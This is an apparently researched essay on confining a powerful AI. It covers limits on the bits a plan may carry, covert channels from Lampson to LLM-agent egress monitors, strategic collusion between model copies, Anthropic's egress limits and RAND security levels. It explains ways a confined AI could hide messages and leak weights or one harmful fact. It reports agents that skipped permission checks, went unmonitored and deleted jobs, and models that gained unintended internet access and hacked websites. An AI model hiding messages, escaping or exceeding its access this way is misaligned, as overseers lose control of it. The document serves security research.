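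The method needs a way to check a "no" answer. One valid design proves that such a design exists, but proving that none exists is much harder. The post's solution is an interactive proof, in which the checker questions a more powerful but untrustworthy prover. For example, suppose a friend claims they can tell two brands of cola apart, and you can't. You pour one at random, out of sight, and ask which it is, then repeat the test. Someone guessing would get 20 in a row right less than once in a million attempts, so a run of 20 would convince you even though you still can't taste the difference.

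Computer scientists have proved that a checker that makes secret random choices can verify the answer to any yes-or-no problem a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long solving it took. The post leaves open how much extra work the AI would have to do, which might be enough to make the method impractical.

### One plan compared with a whole model

Dalrymple's plans are far longer than an oracle's answers. In a comment on *A list of core AI safety problems*, he describes the plan that leaves the box as "a much smaller policy network". A policy network is a neural network that takes the current state of a system, such as an electricity grid, and outputs the next action.

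He does not give the network's size, but if it had 10 million 16-bit weights, it would take up 160 million bits, or 20 megabytes. A model with a trillion 8-bit weights takes up a terabyte, which is 50,000 times as much.

| What leaves the box | Approximate size in bits |
|---|---|
| A "yes" or "no" | 1 |
| A choice from 1,000 answers | 10 |
| A 200-word email | 8,000 |
| A policy network with 10 million weights | 160 million |
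| A model with a trillion weights, at 8 bits each | 8 trillion |

One plan is therefore too small to hold a copy of the model, but 50,000 plans together could hold one. Sending that many would take 137 years at one a day but only 50 days at 1,000 a day, so the keepers need to cap the running total as well as the size of each plan.

Twenty megabytes can also hold things other than weights, such as the text of about twenty thick novels. Drexler assumes in his proposal that a superintelligent learner could be far more compact than a system full of knowledge. If such a learner fitted into 20 megabytes, a single plan could contain it, although it would need computers and data outside the box to become capable again. Nobody knows how small such a learner could be. The ratio of 50,000 is good evidence that the original weights would stay inside, but much weaker evidence that a reduced version of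 the system would.

### Removing the choice between equivalent plans

The amount of hidden information a plan can carry depends on how many different plans the checker would have accepted. If the checker would have accepted only one, the AI had no choice to make, so the plan carries no hidden information. With eight acceptable plans, the AI's choice among them can carry 3 bits, however long the plans are.

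Dalrymple's complexity penalty reduces the number of alternatives by discouraging padding. It cannot eliminate them all, though, because no general method can confirm that a program is the shortest one that does its job.

Dalrymple described several further measures in a discussion under *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]*. The post proposes letting an untrusted AI drive a car while simple, provably correct code restricts what it may do. A commenter objected that hidden messages could get through unless something limited the bits that the code could not account for. The post's author replied that a hidden message is useful only if someone outside can read it, and that the code should then be able to detect it too. But the recipient may have information that the code lacks, as when two people have agreed on a private signal.

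Dalrymple's approach does not depend on finding the message. In the easiest case, the plan is provably the only one that meets the specification, so the AI cannot encode a message in its choice of plan.

Other plans differ only in how they are written down, and software can convert them to a standard form. A shopping list of ten items has 3,628,800 possible orders, so the order alone could carry almost 22 bits. Sorting the list alphabetically prevents this by allowing only one order. Similarly, swapping two units within a layer of a policy network, along with their connections, does not change what the network does. The order of 1,000 units could therefore carry about 8,500 bits, roughly as much as the short email in the table, unless software sorts the units by a fixed rule.

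If a standard form of the plan is too hard to compute, the plan can stay in the box and its users can ask only for the next action. They would first have to prove that every equivalent plan would give the same reply to their query.

Most practical problems have many good solutions that behave differently. A grid controller might start either of two power stations first, and no sorting rule makes those the same plan. For such cases, Dalrymple suggests proving an upper limit on the number of acceptable behaviours, then taking its logarithm to find how much information the choice could carry. He would keep this to a very low rate, and thought perhaps 2 bits a day would be acceptable. Sending a terabyte at that rate would take about 11 billion years. The limit is so strict because he also wants to prevent hidden messages to people, to insecure computer systems and to equipment that makes biological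 sequences.

Often there will be too many acceptable behaviours for this to work. The box could then draw a plan at random, since a plan picked by a fair lottery contains no message from the AI. The danger is that the AI might bias the lottery, and a quantity from information theory, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the bias:

D = Σ p(x) log₂ (p(x) / q(x)).

Here q(x) is the chance of plan x in a fair draw, p(x) is its chance in the actual draw, and the sum covers every plan that the actual draw could produce. With eight equally good plans, a fair draw gives D = 0. If the AI always chooses the same plan, D is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. Dalrymple hopes to train the system to spread its choices widely and then to prove a limit on D. He would use a kind of average of all correct behaviour as the fair draw. He said he had not worked out all the details.

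Another participant expected the amount of computation needed to keep growing as the permitted leak approached zero. They thought a limit of around one bit per sentence might be feasible, or 1,000 bits for a plan of 1,000 sentences. This might be enough to rule out a leak of a gigabyte, but not a much smaller one. Such a limit would keep a large model's weights inside the box but leave room for a short message to a person.

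### What a tight limit costs

A tighter limit makes an AI system less useful. In 2019 Armstrong offered $1,000 in prizes for good questions for the two kinds of safe oracle. He admitted in the announcement, *Contest*, that users could not ask these oracles whatever they liked or hold long discussions to clarify terms. People also have to do more of the thinking beforehand, such as writing the list of research projects for an oracle to choose from.

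Users of a theorem oracle must already know which theorem they want proved. In a young field such as AI alignment, much of the work is finding the right theorem. An AI that suggested theorems would be far more helpful, but its suggestions would also give it many ways to influence the research.

A commenter on *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]* saw a similar dilemma for cars. Either the restrictions would be so tight that the car could not drive well, or nobody could prove that the permitted actions were safe. The post's author thought the rules could be simple, since they would mostly limit the car's speed and keep it a safe distance from others. The proof would also cover less than the commenter had in mind, showing only that the car does not cause accidents if its sensors work and other people follow the rules, not that it drives well.

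Armstrong still thought that his two designs could do a surprising amount of useful work. According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest*, the best ideas for the counterfactual oracle used it to speed up difficult human work by predicting what people would have achieved. Wei Dai won the prize for that category. One entry asked the oracle to predict the best future posts on a forum for alignment research. In an entry for the low-bandwidth oracle, people would list possible criticisms of a plan for building safe AI, and the oracle would pick one. The people would then investigate that criticism and another chosen at random.

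Other participants in the contest were less confident. One proposed asking a counterfactual oracle to predict the most useful message its keepers would write a week later, then noticed that a hostile AI might arise during that week and write the message instead. The participant concluded that oracles with long answers were too dangerous to use. Another commenter thought this was too categorical. Low-bandwidth oracles have a milder form of the problem. If one action on the list would stop a hostile AI that was about to arise, the oracle might recommend a different action so that the AI would arise and give it the highest possible reward.

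In *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, Sarma and Hay (2017) also saw promise in systems that only answer questions, and thought they might help researchers with alignment and control. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI* says it is clearly possible to obtain proofs of theorems, along with software and hardware that meet a specification.

According to the post, proofs, software and hardware from an oracle would not be enough to enable a "pivotal act", a single step that would protect the world from other dangerous AI. Designs for molecular machines might be, but it is unclear whether anyone could specify them mathematically. The post cites Yudkowsky's essay *AGI Ruin* for this "safe-but-useless" trade-off. Short answers are of little use to people who think only a pivotal act would make a confined AI worth building, but those who want faster research can already name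 many questions to ask.

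## Lampson's confinement problem and whether few bits mean little harm

Dalrymple's cap and the low-bandwidth oracle both limit how many bits leave the box, on the assumption that a smaller output can do less harm. Computer security has relied on similar limits for half a century, starting with a three-page note by Butler Lampson, who was worried about dishonest software.

### The customer, the service and the bill

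Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagined a customer who lends private data to someone else's program, called the service. The program's owner must receive a copy of the bill, and the service might encode some of the data in the amount. If the customer would not question a difference of less than a dollar, the service could set the last two digits to anything from 00 to 99, which is enough to reveal the customer's age.

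Lampson thought a strict format for bills could reduce this leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", but not to zero. He also pointed out that a leak is harder to notice than bad work because it usually leaves no sign, whereas a customer can use wrong results to claim compensation.

Lampson wanted a way to run any program so that it could not leak data, even if some programs would stop working. Total isolation would achieve this, but it is impractical because almost every program needs the operating system, which other programs also use. Lampson therefore allowed a confined program to call software that the customer trusts, and required the customer to confine any untrusted program it called. The confined program must also retain nothing between jobs, or it could save the customer's data and leak it later. Drexler's specialists meet this requirement because they restart from the same saved state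 before every task.

The operating system then has to block every remaining channel. These are storage that other programs can read, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels that nobody meant to carry information, such as the load the service puts on the machine. Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could find all such channels in a system of even moderate complexity.

Lampson's remedy for leaks through the bill was "masking", in which the customer decides what goes into the channel. The customer calculates the bill from the owner's published prices, and the service can only accept it or refuse the job. Lampson compared this to the purchase orders that companies send their suppliers. Dalrymple's easiest case, a plan that is provably the only one to meet its specification, works the same way because the untrusted party has no choice about the content.

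Masking a covert channel is more demanding. The operating system might have to slow the service, for example, so that its effect on the machine matches what the customer specified. For customers who can accept some leakage, Lampson's less demanding alternative was to limit the channel's capacity. This gave later engineers the working rule of removing a channel if possible and otherwise reducing its capacity.

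A plan that leaves Dalrymple's box is a legitimate channel, like the bill. The keepers cannot close this channel without making the system useless, so they have to decide how much information to let through it.

### How many bits per second are tolerable

The US Defense Department set numerical thresholds for covert channels in its 1985 criteria for trusted computers, which covered machines that hold information at several levels of secrecy. One section, *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, classes a channel's bandwidth as "high" if it exceeds 100 bits per second. Many computer terminals ran at about that speed, and it seemed wrong to call a system secure if it could leak information that fast.

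The guideline accepts channels below 1 bit per second in most settings, because closing slow channels can slow the machine for everyone. It also recommends that systems be able to record the use of any channel that might exceed one bit in ten seconds. These limits are loose for confining an AI, because a channel of 1 bit per second can carry 86,400 bits a day, enough for ten 200-word emails.

Eight years later, the government's National Computer Security Center published *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993), which explains how to apply the criteria. Gligor wrote that no specific policy justified the thresholds of 0.1 and 1 bit per second. He gave two examples of how the right limit depends on what the system holds.

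In the first, a system processes up to 10,000 satellite images of farmland, of about 2 million bits each. A channel of 10,000 bits per second would take more than three minutes to leak one image, and an hour of leaking would release less than 0.2% of the collection. Gligor considered this threat negligible, partly because the system's records would probably expose anyone who used the channel for that long.

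The second system generates 64-bit encryption keys that stay in use for eight hours. A channel of 0.1 bits per second could leak a key in under 11 minutes, leaving it exposed for most of those eight hours. Gligor suggested a limit of 0.002 bits per second, one five-millionth of the rate he would allow for the images.

Operators can slow a channel by adding delays or random noise. One method, "fuzzy time", makes the clock less precise for programs, and Gligor reports that it reduced one system's performance by only 5 or 6%. Operators can also keep records to discourage misuse, but the records generally cannot show what leaked, because the sender may have encrypted it.

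Capacity is also a long-run average, which makes it a poor guide to short messages. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, describe a channel that takes 1 tick of a clock to send the first bit, 2 ticks for the second, 4 for the third, and so on. Sending n bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 ticks, so the capacity is

lim n / (2ⁿ − 1) = 0 as n grows.

This zero-capacity channel can still deliver a four-bit message without error in 15 ticks. Moskowitz and Kang therefore proposed using a "small message criterion" alongside capacity. It specifies what length of leaked message the operators will tolerate, and how quickly and accurately the message may get out.

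They also argued that many practical high-security systems can never eliminate covert channels entirely, because the countermeasures make the systems slow or unreliable. One example is a database in which several users must approve every change, so their votes could carry a message. Random rejections would garble the message but also block legitimate changes. If each of 15 users rejects a change with probability p, approval takes an average of 1/(1 − p)¹⁵ attempts, which is about 5 when p is 10% and about 640 when it is 35%.

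### Measuring leaks from language-model agents

AI agents built on language models send many messages, and some also produce images and sound, so they have far more legitimate output than Lampson's service. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) describes a monitor that checks everything an agent sends. Metere assumes that an attacker already controls the agent's output and knows how the monitor works.

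The best hidden messages are statistically indistinguishable from ordinary text, so the monitor rewrites messages into a standard form. This removes the choices that could carry hidden information, without the monitor having to detect it. The monitor also keeps a running estimate of the hidden bits sent to each destination, and can delay or block further suspicious messages once the estimate reaches a limit.

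To test the monitor, Metere hid random bits in messages, passed the messages through it, and had a receiver who knew the hiding method try to recover them. If X is the bit sent and Y is the bit recovered, the remaining capacity is their mutual information:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y))].

Here p(x,y) is the proportion of trials in which bit x was sent and bit y was recovered, and p(x) and p(y) are the proportions for each bit separately. For random bits, the result is 1 if the receiver is always right and 0 if the recovered bit is unrelated to the one sent.

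Counting correct answers would be simpler but slightly misleading. A receiver who always answers "0" has learned nothing, but might be right 55 times out of 100 by luck. With the usual conversion from accuracy to capacity, this would count as a leak of about 0.007 bits per bit sent. Mutual information is exactly zero in this case, because the answer never varies. Metere also applies the standard Miller-Madow correction, because small samples tend to make mutual information look too high.

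The tests covered fifteen channels in text, images and sound. With every defence switched on, fourteen had no measurable capacity. The exception was the overall brightness of images, which the monitor cannot standardise completely without ruining the images. It rounds the brightness to one of eight levels, so the brightness of each image can carry at most log₂ 8, or 3 bits. Using two levels would reduce this to 1 bit.

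These results depend on strict settings. With the default settings, the parts of the monitor that might damage honest messages only record what they find, and the average reduction across the text channels was about 60%. A result of zero also applies only to the hiding methods tested, and Metere invites others to add more. The design assumes the computer running the monitor is trustworthy, and it exempts images and sound that carry a valid signature from an approved program.

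Even a perfect monitor of this kind would let the agent leak one bit, because the agent can choose whether to send a message. Metere aims to make leaks too slow to be useful for stealing a password or a customer's record. The tests use random secrets, in which every bit matters equally, but in real data some facts are usually much more damaging than others.

### Spending one bit on the worst fact

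*A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) returns to Lampson's bill, but the billing code is now part of a large old program that its owner cannot easily rewrite or share. The customer can check that the bill looks plausible but cannot calculate it, so masking no longer works. The only guarantee left is that the total leak cannot exceed the channel's capacity multiplied by the number of bills.

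The service and its owner are also strategic, meaning that each can reason about what the other knows and will do. This lets them coordinate without agreeing on a plan first. Two friends who lose each other in Paris without their phones might both go to the Eiffel Tower, because each expects the other to think of it. Game theorists call such an obvious choice a Schelling point. Similarly, the service and its owner might both work out which fact about the customer would do the most damage.

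The bill then has to carry only the answer, because both sides already know the question. Suppose the customer's medical record is a megabyte and the keepers have limited the leak to one bit. The owner would learn practically nothing from a random bit of the file, but a strategic service could use its one bit to reveal whether the customer has a particular disease.

The limit on information holds in both cases, but it limits the harm only in the first. Schroeder de Witt argues that inferring small harm from a small leak assumes the sender will not pick out the most harmful fact. That assumption is safe for ordinary software, which does not select a credit score over any other fragment of a record, but not for an agent that can work out what the recipient would most like to know.

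Schroeder de Witt accepts that this is compression, with shared knowledge serving as a codebook. The classical theory's limits on information remain correct because the theory already allows for any code. But he worries that strategic agents choose what to keep in the compressed message according to the damage it will do.

Parts of the argument are older. Gligor used encryption keys to show that a slow channel can be dangerous, and Moskowitz and Kang used short messages. Researchers on quantitative information flow measure leaks by their value to an attacker, but in that work the analyst decides beforehand which information is valuable. Schroeder de Witt's agents can decide for themselves, using shared knowledge that the analyst may not have. An operator can give a key extra protection, but nobody can list every damaging yes-or-no fact that someone could derive from a large file.

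Schroeder de Witt argues that trained AI agents are naturally in this position. Nobody can certify that such an agent has no hidden channel, because nobody can fully specify how it will behave. Agents that learn to cooperate also settle on one of many equally good conventions, and an outsider who cannot repeat their training generally cannot predict which. He cites studies in which language models made matching choices in coordination games, and early evidence that success depends on shared material, repeated contact and common knowledge.

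He thinks more capable monitors may not restore the balance, because they would mainly get better at finding and narrowing channels, while more capable agents would get better at using whatever capacity was left. Audits in which an overseer poses as an accomplice to see whether an agent responds would also fail if agents could verify each other's identity.

The note contains no experiments of its own. It shows that a small leak can do great harm, but not how often today's agents would cause such harm without help. The possibility alone is a reason for concern when a box is meant to hold a superintelligence.

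### Three conditions that restore the inference

A limit on leaked bits does limit harm, according to Schroeder de Witt, if the keepers can establish any one of three things:

1. The sender is not strategic.
2. The sender and recipient share too little knowledge to settle on the same harmful fact.
3. The remaining capacity is smaller than the entropy of the most harmful fact available to them.

Entropy is the average number of bits needed to convey the fact. It is 1 bit for a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. If the question is whether someone has a disease that affects one person in 100, it is only about 0.08 bits, because the answer is nearly always "no".

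The third condition is easy to meet when harm requires a lot of data. Gligor's satellite images are an example, because a few leaked bits of a photograph are worthless. When a single fact can do the damage, the keepers have to remove practically all of the channel's capacity. The limit also has to apply to the total leaked across all messages.

### What the objection means for the cap on plans

Dalrymple cannot meet the first condition, because his box has to hold a superintelligence that may be looking for a way out. He can still meet the third condition for the main harm his cap is meant to prevent, the escape of the system's weights. A recipient needs nearly all of a model's weights to run it, and a terabyte of weights will not fit into a 20-megabyte plan, even if the sender and recipient agree on which bits matter most.

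Other researchers use the size of models in the same way. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from MIRI, a research institute in California, considers how inspectors could check what an AI data centre is doing. It recommends tolerating leaks of a few thousand bits per second, because this makes the defences much cheaper. At 5,000 bits per second, a model with 70 billion 8-bit weights would take more than three years to leak.

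That rate is 50 times the level considered high in the 1985 guideline. The table compares how long different leaks would take at the rates these writers discuss.

| Rate | Where it comes from | One yes-or-no fact | A 64-bit key | A terabyte of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 bits per second | MIRI's example | Under a second | Under a second | 51 years |
| 100 bits per second | "High" in the 1985 criteria | Under a second | Under a second | 2,500 years |
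| 1 bit per second | Usually acceptable in the 1985 criteria | 1 second | 1 minute | 250,000 years |
| 0.1 bits per second | Level for keeping records in the 1985 criteria | 10 seconds | 11 minutes | 2.5 million years |
| 2 bits per day | Dalrymple's suggestion | 12 hours | 32 days | 11 billion years |

Even the loosest of these limits would delay the theft of a very large model's weights for decades, but even the strictest would let a yes-or-no fact out within a day. The figures for weights assume that the recipient starts with nothing. If a closely related model is already public, the recipient may need much less than a terabyte, and the keepers should allow for this when they set the cap.

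The objection therefore refutes any broader claim that a small output is harmless. Suppose the confined system designs a controller for an electricity grid and learns from its model of the grid which of 1,000 substations would cause a national blackout if it failed. Naming that substation takes 10 bits, and the controller may contain 160 million bits. At Dalrymple's 2 bits per day, the name could leak in five days.

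A message like this is useful only to a recipient who knows what to look for. The keepers could try to meet the second condition by controlling what information the system has about people outside, as Babcock and colleagues recommended. This would be hardest if the recipient were another copy of the same model. The two copies would have learned the same things and would tend to reason the same way, so each could make a good guess at what the other would choose to send.

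### Checking what a plan does as well as its length

Dalrymple would cap the length of plans and also have a checker test them against a specification. A plan with a single instruction to open a dam would fit under any cap, but the checker should reject it if the specification rules out floods.

*A list of core AI safety problems* notes that nobody could know enough about the world to prove that no unlucky coincidence will ever cause a catastrophe. The proof that comes with a plan therefore only has to put an upper limit on the probability of a catastrophe.

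That limits harm rather than information, and it is close to what Schroeder de Witt wants, which is for security arguments to establish which outcomes remain possible and how bad they could be, whatever messages still get through. If the proof and the model are correct, a controller will keep the grid's voltage within safe limits even if its code contains a hidden message.

The proof helps less against someone who reads the message and acts on it. The checker might accept two controllers that are equally safe for the grid. A saboteur could then learn something about the weak substation from the AI's choice between them, and use it to do damage. The proof covers this only if the model includes the saboteur and what they could learn from the plan.

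Such people are difficult to include in the model. If the model lets them take any possible action, some of them will cause a catastrophe under every plan, and the checker will reject every plan. If it limits their actions, the limits have to be accurate for someone who has just learned a dangerous secret.

The keepers therefore still need the measures that reduce the AI's choice between acceptable plans, such as standard forms and fair lotteries. For a yes-or-no fact with equally likely answers, these measures must keep the total leak below one bit for as long as the fact remains dangerous. At Dalrymple's 2 bits per day, the leak would reach one bit in 12 hours.

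A provably unique plan comes closest to leaking nothing, but the AI could still fail to produce it, just as Lampson's service could refuse a job, so each request can leak up to one bit. Where one bit could do serious damage, the keepers would have to leave the underlying data out of the box or prevent anyone who could use that bit from seeing whether the AI produced a plan.

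## Limits on outgoing data at AI companies

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, already limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold its models' weights. The limit has to be far looser than Dalrymple's 2 bits a day because a commercial model answers many customers. It also has the narrower purpose of stopping anyone from copying the weights.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt set out the idea in February 2024, in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. Model weights are very large files, unlike most data that people want to protect, such as source code or a dissident's emails. In the most extreme version of the proposal, the developer caps the total amount of data that the servers running the model may upload. Customers would still receive answers, but even an attacker with complete control of those servers could not get the weights out. A separate device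 has to enforce the cap, because an attacker who controlled the servers could switch off a limit that ran on them.

### Size, rate and time

The time a copy needs to leave is its size divided by the permitted rate:

time in seconds = size in bits / rate in bits per second.

A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so sending one at 1 million bits per second takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days. Sending a model five times as large takes five times as long, and raising the cap tenfold cuts the time to a tenth.

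| Permitted rate (bits per second) | 100 gigabytes | 1 terabyte | 5 terabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 93 days | 2.5 years | 13 years |
| 1 million | 9 days | 93 days | 15 months |
| 100 million | 2 hours | 22 hours | 5 days |
| 10 billion | 80 seconds | 13 minutes | 67 minutes |

Sending text takes much less capacity than sending model weights. At 40 bits a word, a person reading 300 words a minute takes in 200 bits per second. A connection of 1 million bits per second could supply text to 5,000 people reading continuously, but it would take about three months to send a terabyte of weights.

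Limiting the rate of outgoing data only slows a theft of the weights. Over a year, 1 million bits per second adds up to nearly 4 terabytes. The operator must either cap the total below the size of the weights, as in Greenblatt's extreme version, or discover the theft before it is complete.

### Anthropic's safeguards of May 2025

Anthropic combined a rate limit with detection. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). It could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons capable of mass killing, though it had not established that the model needed the safeguards. Some safeguards filter the model's responses to users. Others protect the weights, because a thief could run a stolen copy without the filters.

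Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes some of more than 100 new security controls. Many are standard practice elsewhere. For example, employees who need access to the model weights must identify themselves with a physical security key, explain why they need access and get temporary approval from a second person.

Anthropic considered its "egress bandwidth controls" more unusual and experimental. They restrict the flow of data out of the secure environments where the model weights are kept, and security systems can block unusually heavy traffic. The company called these controls preliminary and planned to lower the limits until even attackers who had already broken into much of its network would find it very difficult to remove the weights before someone noticed. The report does not give the permitted rate, so outsiders cannot work out how long a theft would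 take.

According to Anthropic's announcement *Activating ASL3 protections*, work on the limits made the company find out what data was leaving its systems, which improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. This early benefit had little to do with the size of the weights.

A cap on outgoing data gives a company more time to stop a theft, but this helps only if someone notices the theft, and Anthropic has missed other kinds of problems. A security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes an employee who gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster of computers with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and none of them was monitored. The company found out only because one of them deleted many other jobs. An employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks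 testing Anthropic's monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which the company has since fixed.

Those failures concern monitors that try to judge what an AI is doing, which is harder than measuring how much data leaves a building. Anthropic used one such monitor on as little as 0.02% of some internal traffic. A device that counts bytes can measure all the data that passes through it, though someone still has to decide what is unusual and respond in time.

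### Attackers the safeguards are not meant to stop

Anthropic designed the ASL-3 safeguards to resist activists, criminal and terrorist groups, corporate spies, ordinary insiders, and government hackers who use broad, untargeted methods. The company does not claim protection against states that target it specifically, or against roughly ten other groups with comparable resources that can develop attacks using previously unknown flaws.

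It also excludes "sophisticated insiders", defined as people who have continuing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. These are the employees best placed to steal the weights. Until 14 May 2025, Anthropic's policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The requirement for a second person's approval still makes theft harder for sophisticated insiders, but the company does not promise that it would stop them.

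A confined superintelligence would have much in common with the attackers on this list, because it would run permanently on the systems that process its weights and might find flaws that nobody else knew about. The ASL-3 safeguards as a whole are therefore not evidence that a company could confine one. A cap on outgoing data could still help if the AI could not alter it or find another way out, because even a superintelligence cannot send a terabyte faster than the connection allows.

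Anthropic's February 2026 risk report assesses several dangers, including a model's escape, or "self-exfiltration". After the August report, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he was unconvinced the company could reliably stop future models from escaping. He doubted its monitoring partly because models had gained unintended internet access during an evaluation and hacked three real websites, and Anthropic discovered this only in a later review.

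Critics also doubt that Anthropic is protected against every attacker on its own list. Customers can use Claude through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* points out that a promise to resist corporate spies must cover any who work for those three companies. Anthropic requires its partners to have equivalent controls, including approving and recording access. Someone at Anthropic replied that, in their personal view, the weights were well protected even from partners' employees who could physically reach the machines. Outsiders have too little information to settle the disagreement.

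### How low the cap can go

A popular AI service has to send out a lot of text. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in February 2024 that the company's models were producing about 100 billion words a day. At 40 bits a word, that is half a terabyte a day. A single cap on outgoing data high enough to allow all this text would also allow a terabyte of model weights to leave in two days.

In the discussion under *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, someone defending the proposal wrote that a laboratory's total outgoing data is reasonably likely to be similar in scale to the weights of its best model, and called this a core assumption of the method. If the answers sent to customers total thousands of times the size of the weights, a cap high enough to allow them cannot prevent theft of the weights.

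Operators can improve the ratio by dividing the traffic among data centres. If 50 data centres shared those 100 billion words equally, each would need to send 10 gigabytes a day, and a terabyte would take 100 days to leave any one of them. Operators would still have to watch the combined total, in case an attacker had broken into several sites.

Compression can help both the operator and a thief. Ordinary software can shrink English text to about a third of its size, so an operator who compresses replies before they leave can set a lower cap without turning customers away. But a thief can shrink the weights too. Developers often store each weight in fewer bits, which makes a model cheaper to run but somewhat lowers its quality. If a usable copy takes up a quarter of the original space, the 93 days become 23. The operator should therefore base the cap on the smallest copy that would still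 be worth stealing.

### What a cap on volume lets through

A cap on outgoing data sized for model weights does not protect small secrets, such as the methods a company uses to train its models. These could leak under the cap, just as Gligor's encryption keys could leak through a slow channel.

A cap on outgoing data also does not stop people from using a model where it is, or limit what they ask it to do. In April 2026, a few contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic obtained a key that let them use models without authorisation, including Claude Mythos Preview, one of the most capable. They took no weights, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the contractors had been able to use Mythos Preview for about two weeks.

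People can also reproduce some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic's August 2026 report defines a successful distillation attack as one that collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and makes another model measurably better at high-risk tasks. If each transcript were 10,000 words long, 10,000 of them would take up half a gigabyte and could be sent out in just over an hour at 1 million bits per second.

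Anthropic defends against distillation by changing the text that users see. It shows them a summary of the model's reasoning, and a smaller model paraphrases some of the text that the main model writes between its actions. To test these defences, Anthropic trained other models on the altered transcripts. These models improved clearly less at coding and cyberattacks than they would have without the defences, but the results for biology were mixed. The company describes the defences as "not yet highly robust" against people who try to get around them.

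Operators could also inspect outgoing data for signs of weights. *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* proposes using a language model to measure how surprising the outgoing text is, because encoded weights would look more like noise than normal writing, which is fairly predictable. But Metere's work on covert channels shows that well-hidden data can be statistically indistinguishable from ordinary text. Since 2025, researchers including Roy Rinberg and colleagues have instead checked a model's outputs by recomputing them.

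### The measure in 2026

Anthropic still relies on egress limits. In its February 2026 risk report, it listed them first among ten notable controls and said they make stealing "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect. That is a more modest claim than the original aim of making such a theft very difficult to complete. The August report also lists ten controls, including the limits, but Anthropic withheld caveats about six of them from the public version without identifying which six. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the egress limits have important exceptions.

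The May 2025 report described the limits as a step towards networks with no outside connection, which the company thought it might eventually need for its weights. In 2026 Anthropic began a small trial of such networks. According to its *Previous goals*, the purpose was to learn how extreme security would affect staff productivity. In May Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years, by which time powerful AI might exist. By October it had built prototypes and planned to run models for use in isolated environments "in the near future". It had given less attention to the physical security that such a site would need.

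Other companies' published measures are harder to compare. OpenAI said in 2024 that its research network could send data only to approved internet addresses. This restricts where data can go, while Anthropic's control restricts how quickly it can leave. A company could use both. Google DeepMind bases its security goals on RAND's scale of increasingly capable attackers, but these goals don't specify how much data its systems may send.

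There is also little independent evidence about how well these limits work. Anthropic said in 2025 that outside auditors had suggested important improvements to its early ASL-3 design, but it did not publish their findings on the egress limits. The trust that can request an external review of the August 2026 report had not done so when the report came out.

In that report, Anthropic says that no leading AI developer, itself included, can currently protect its weights from the most capable states. It expects this to get harder as companies add data centres with uneven security. Better defences against misuse and distillation may add to the problem by making weight theft more attractive by comparison.

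## Restricting physical access: security levels and the Guillotine design

A cap on network traffic does not stop someone from copying the weights onto a drive and walking out. Dalrymple's argument therefore depends on strict control of access to the hardware, but he does not explain in his short entry what that would involve. Much of the detail can be found in a RAND document for companies that want to protect their models from theft, and in a description of Guillotine, a computer design for holding a model that may itself be hostile.

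### RAND's five levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sets out five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should stop. RAND interviewed more than 30 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry for the report.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Who can get near the hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Whoever an ordinary cloud provider admits |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Authorised people, past a guard, with a record of visitors |
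| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | People who pass at least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | No one person or pair without further approval, and no phones or laptops |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Nobody alone, and everyone past several armed guards |

The higher levels also require independent layers of defence, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. Level 3 needs two layers, level 4 needs four and level 5 needs eight.

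Many of the rules limit what one employee can do. At level 3, RAND suggests that at most 50 people work directly with the weights on an isolated network, and that at most 20 be able to copy them. Several people, including a senior executive, must approve each full copy. Two people must approve any change to sensitive software, and level 4 adds a delay of about a day so that others can notice a malicious change. Level 4 also includes staff checks like those the US uses for people who work with nuclear weapons.

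The experts' estimates show why RAND does not rely on loyalty. The experts give a well-resourced criminal group a 60 to 80% chance of succeeding through bribery against a typical target. For a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states, they estimate the chance at above 80%. If several people have to approve an action, bribing one of them is not enough.

At level 5, the weights stay on a completely isolated network or inside a device that can run the model but cannot release its weights. RAND knew of no such device in 2024. At most 50 gigabytes a month may leave the isolated network, whether by cable, drive or paper, so removing a terabyte would take 20 months. Technicians physically remove or disable cameras, speakers and wireless parts, and inspect the machines about once a week for drill holes, replaced cables and hidden devices. People who handle sensitive material get personal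 protection, which makes them harder to threaten.

RAND concluded that level 5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Its experts disagreed most about the top two levels. Some thought the measures for level 3 would stop every attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about whether companies had to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people or fewer.

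### Progress towards level 5

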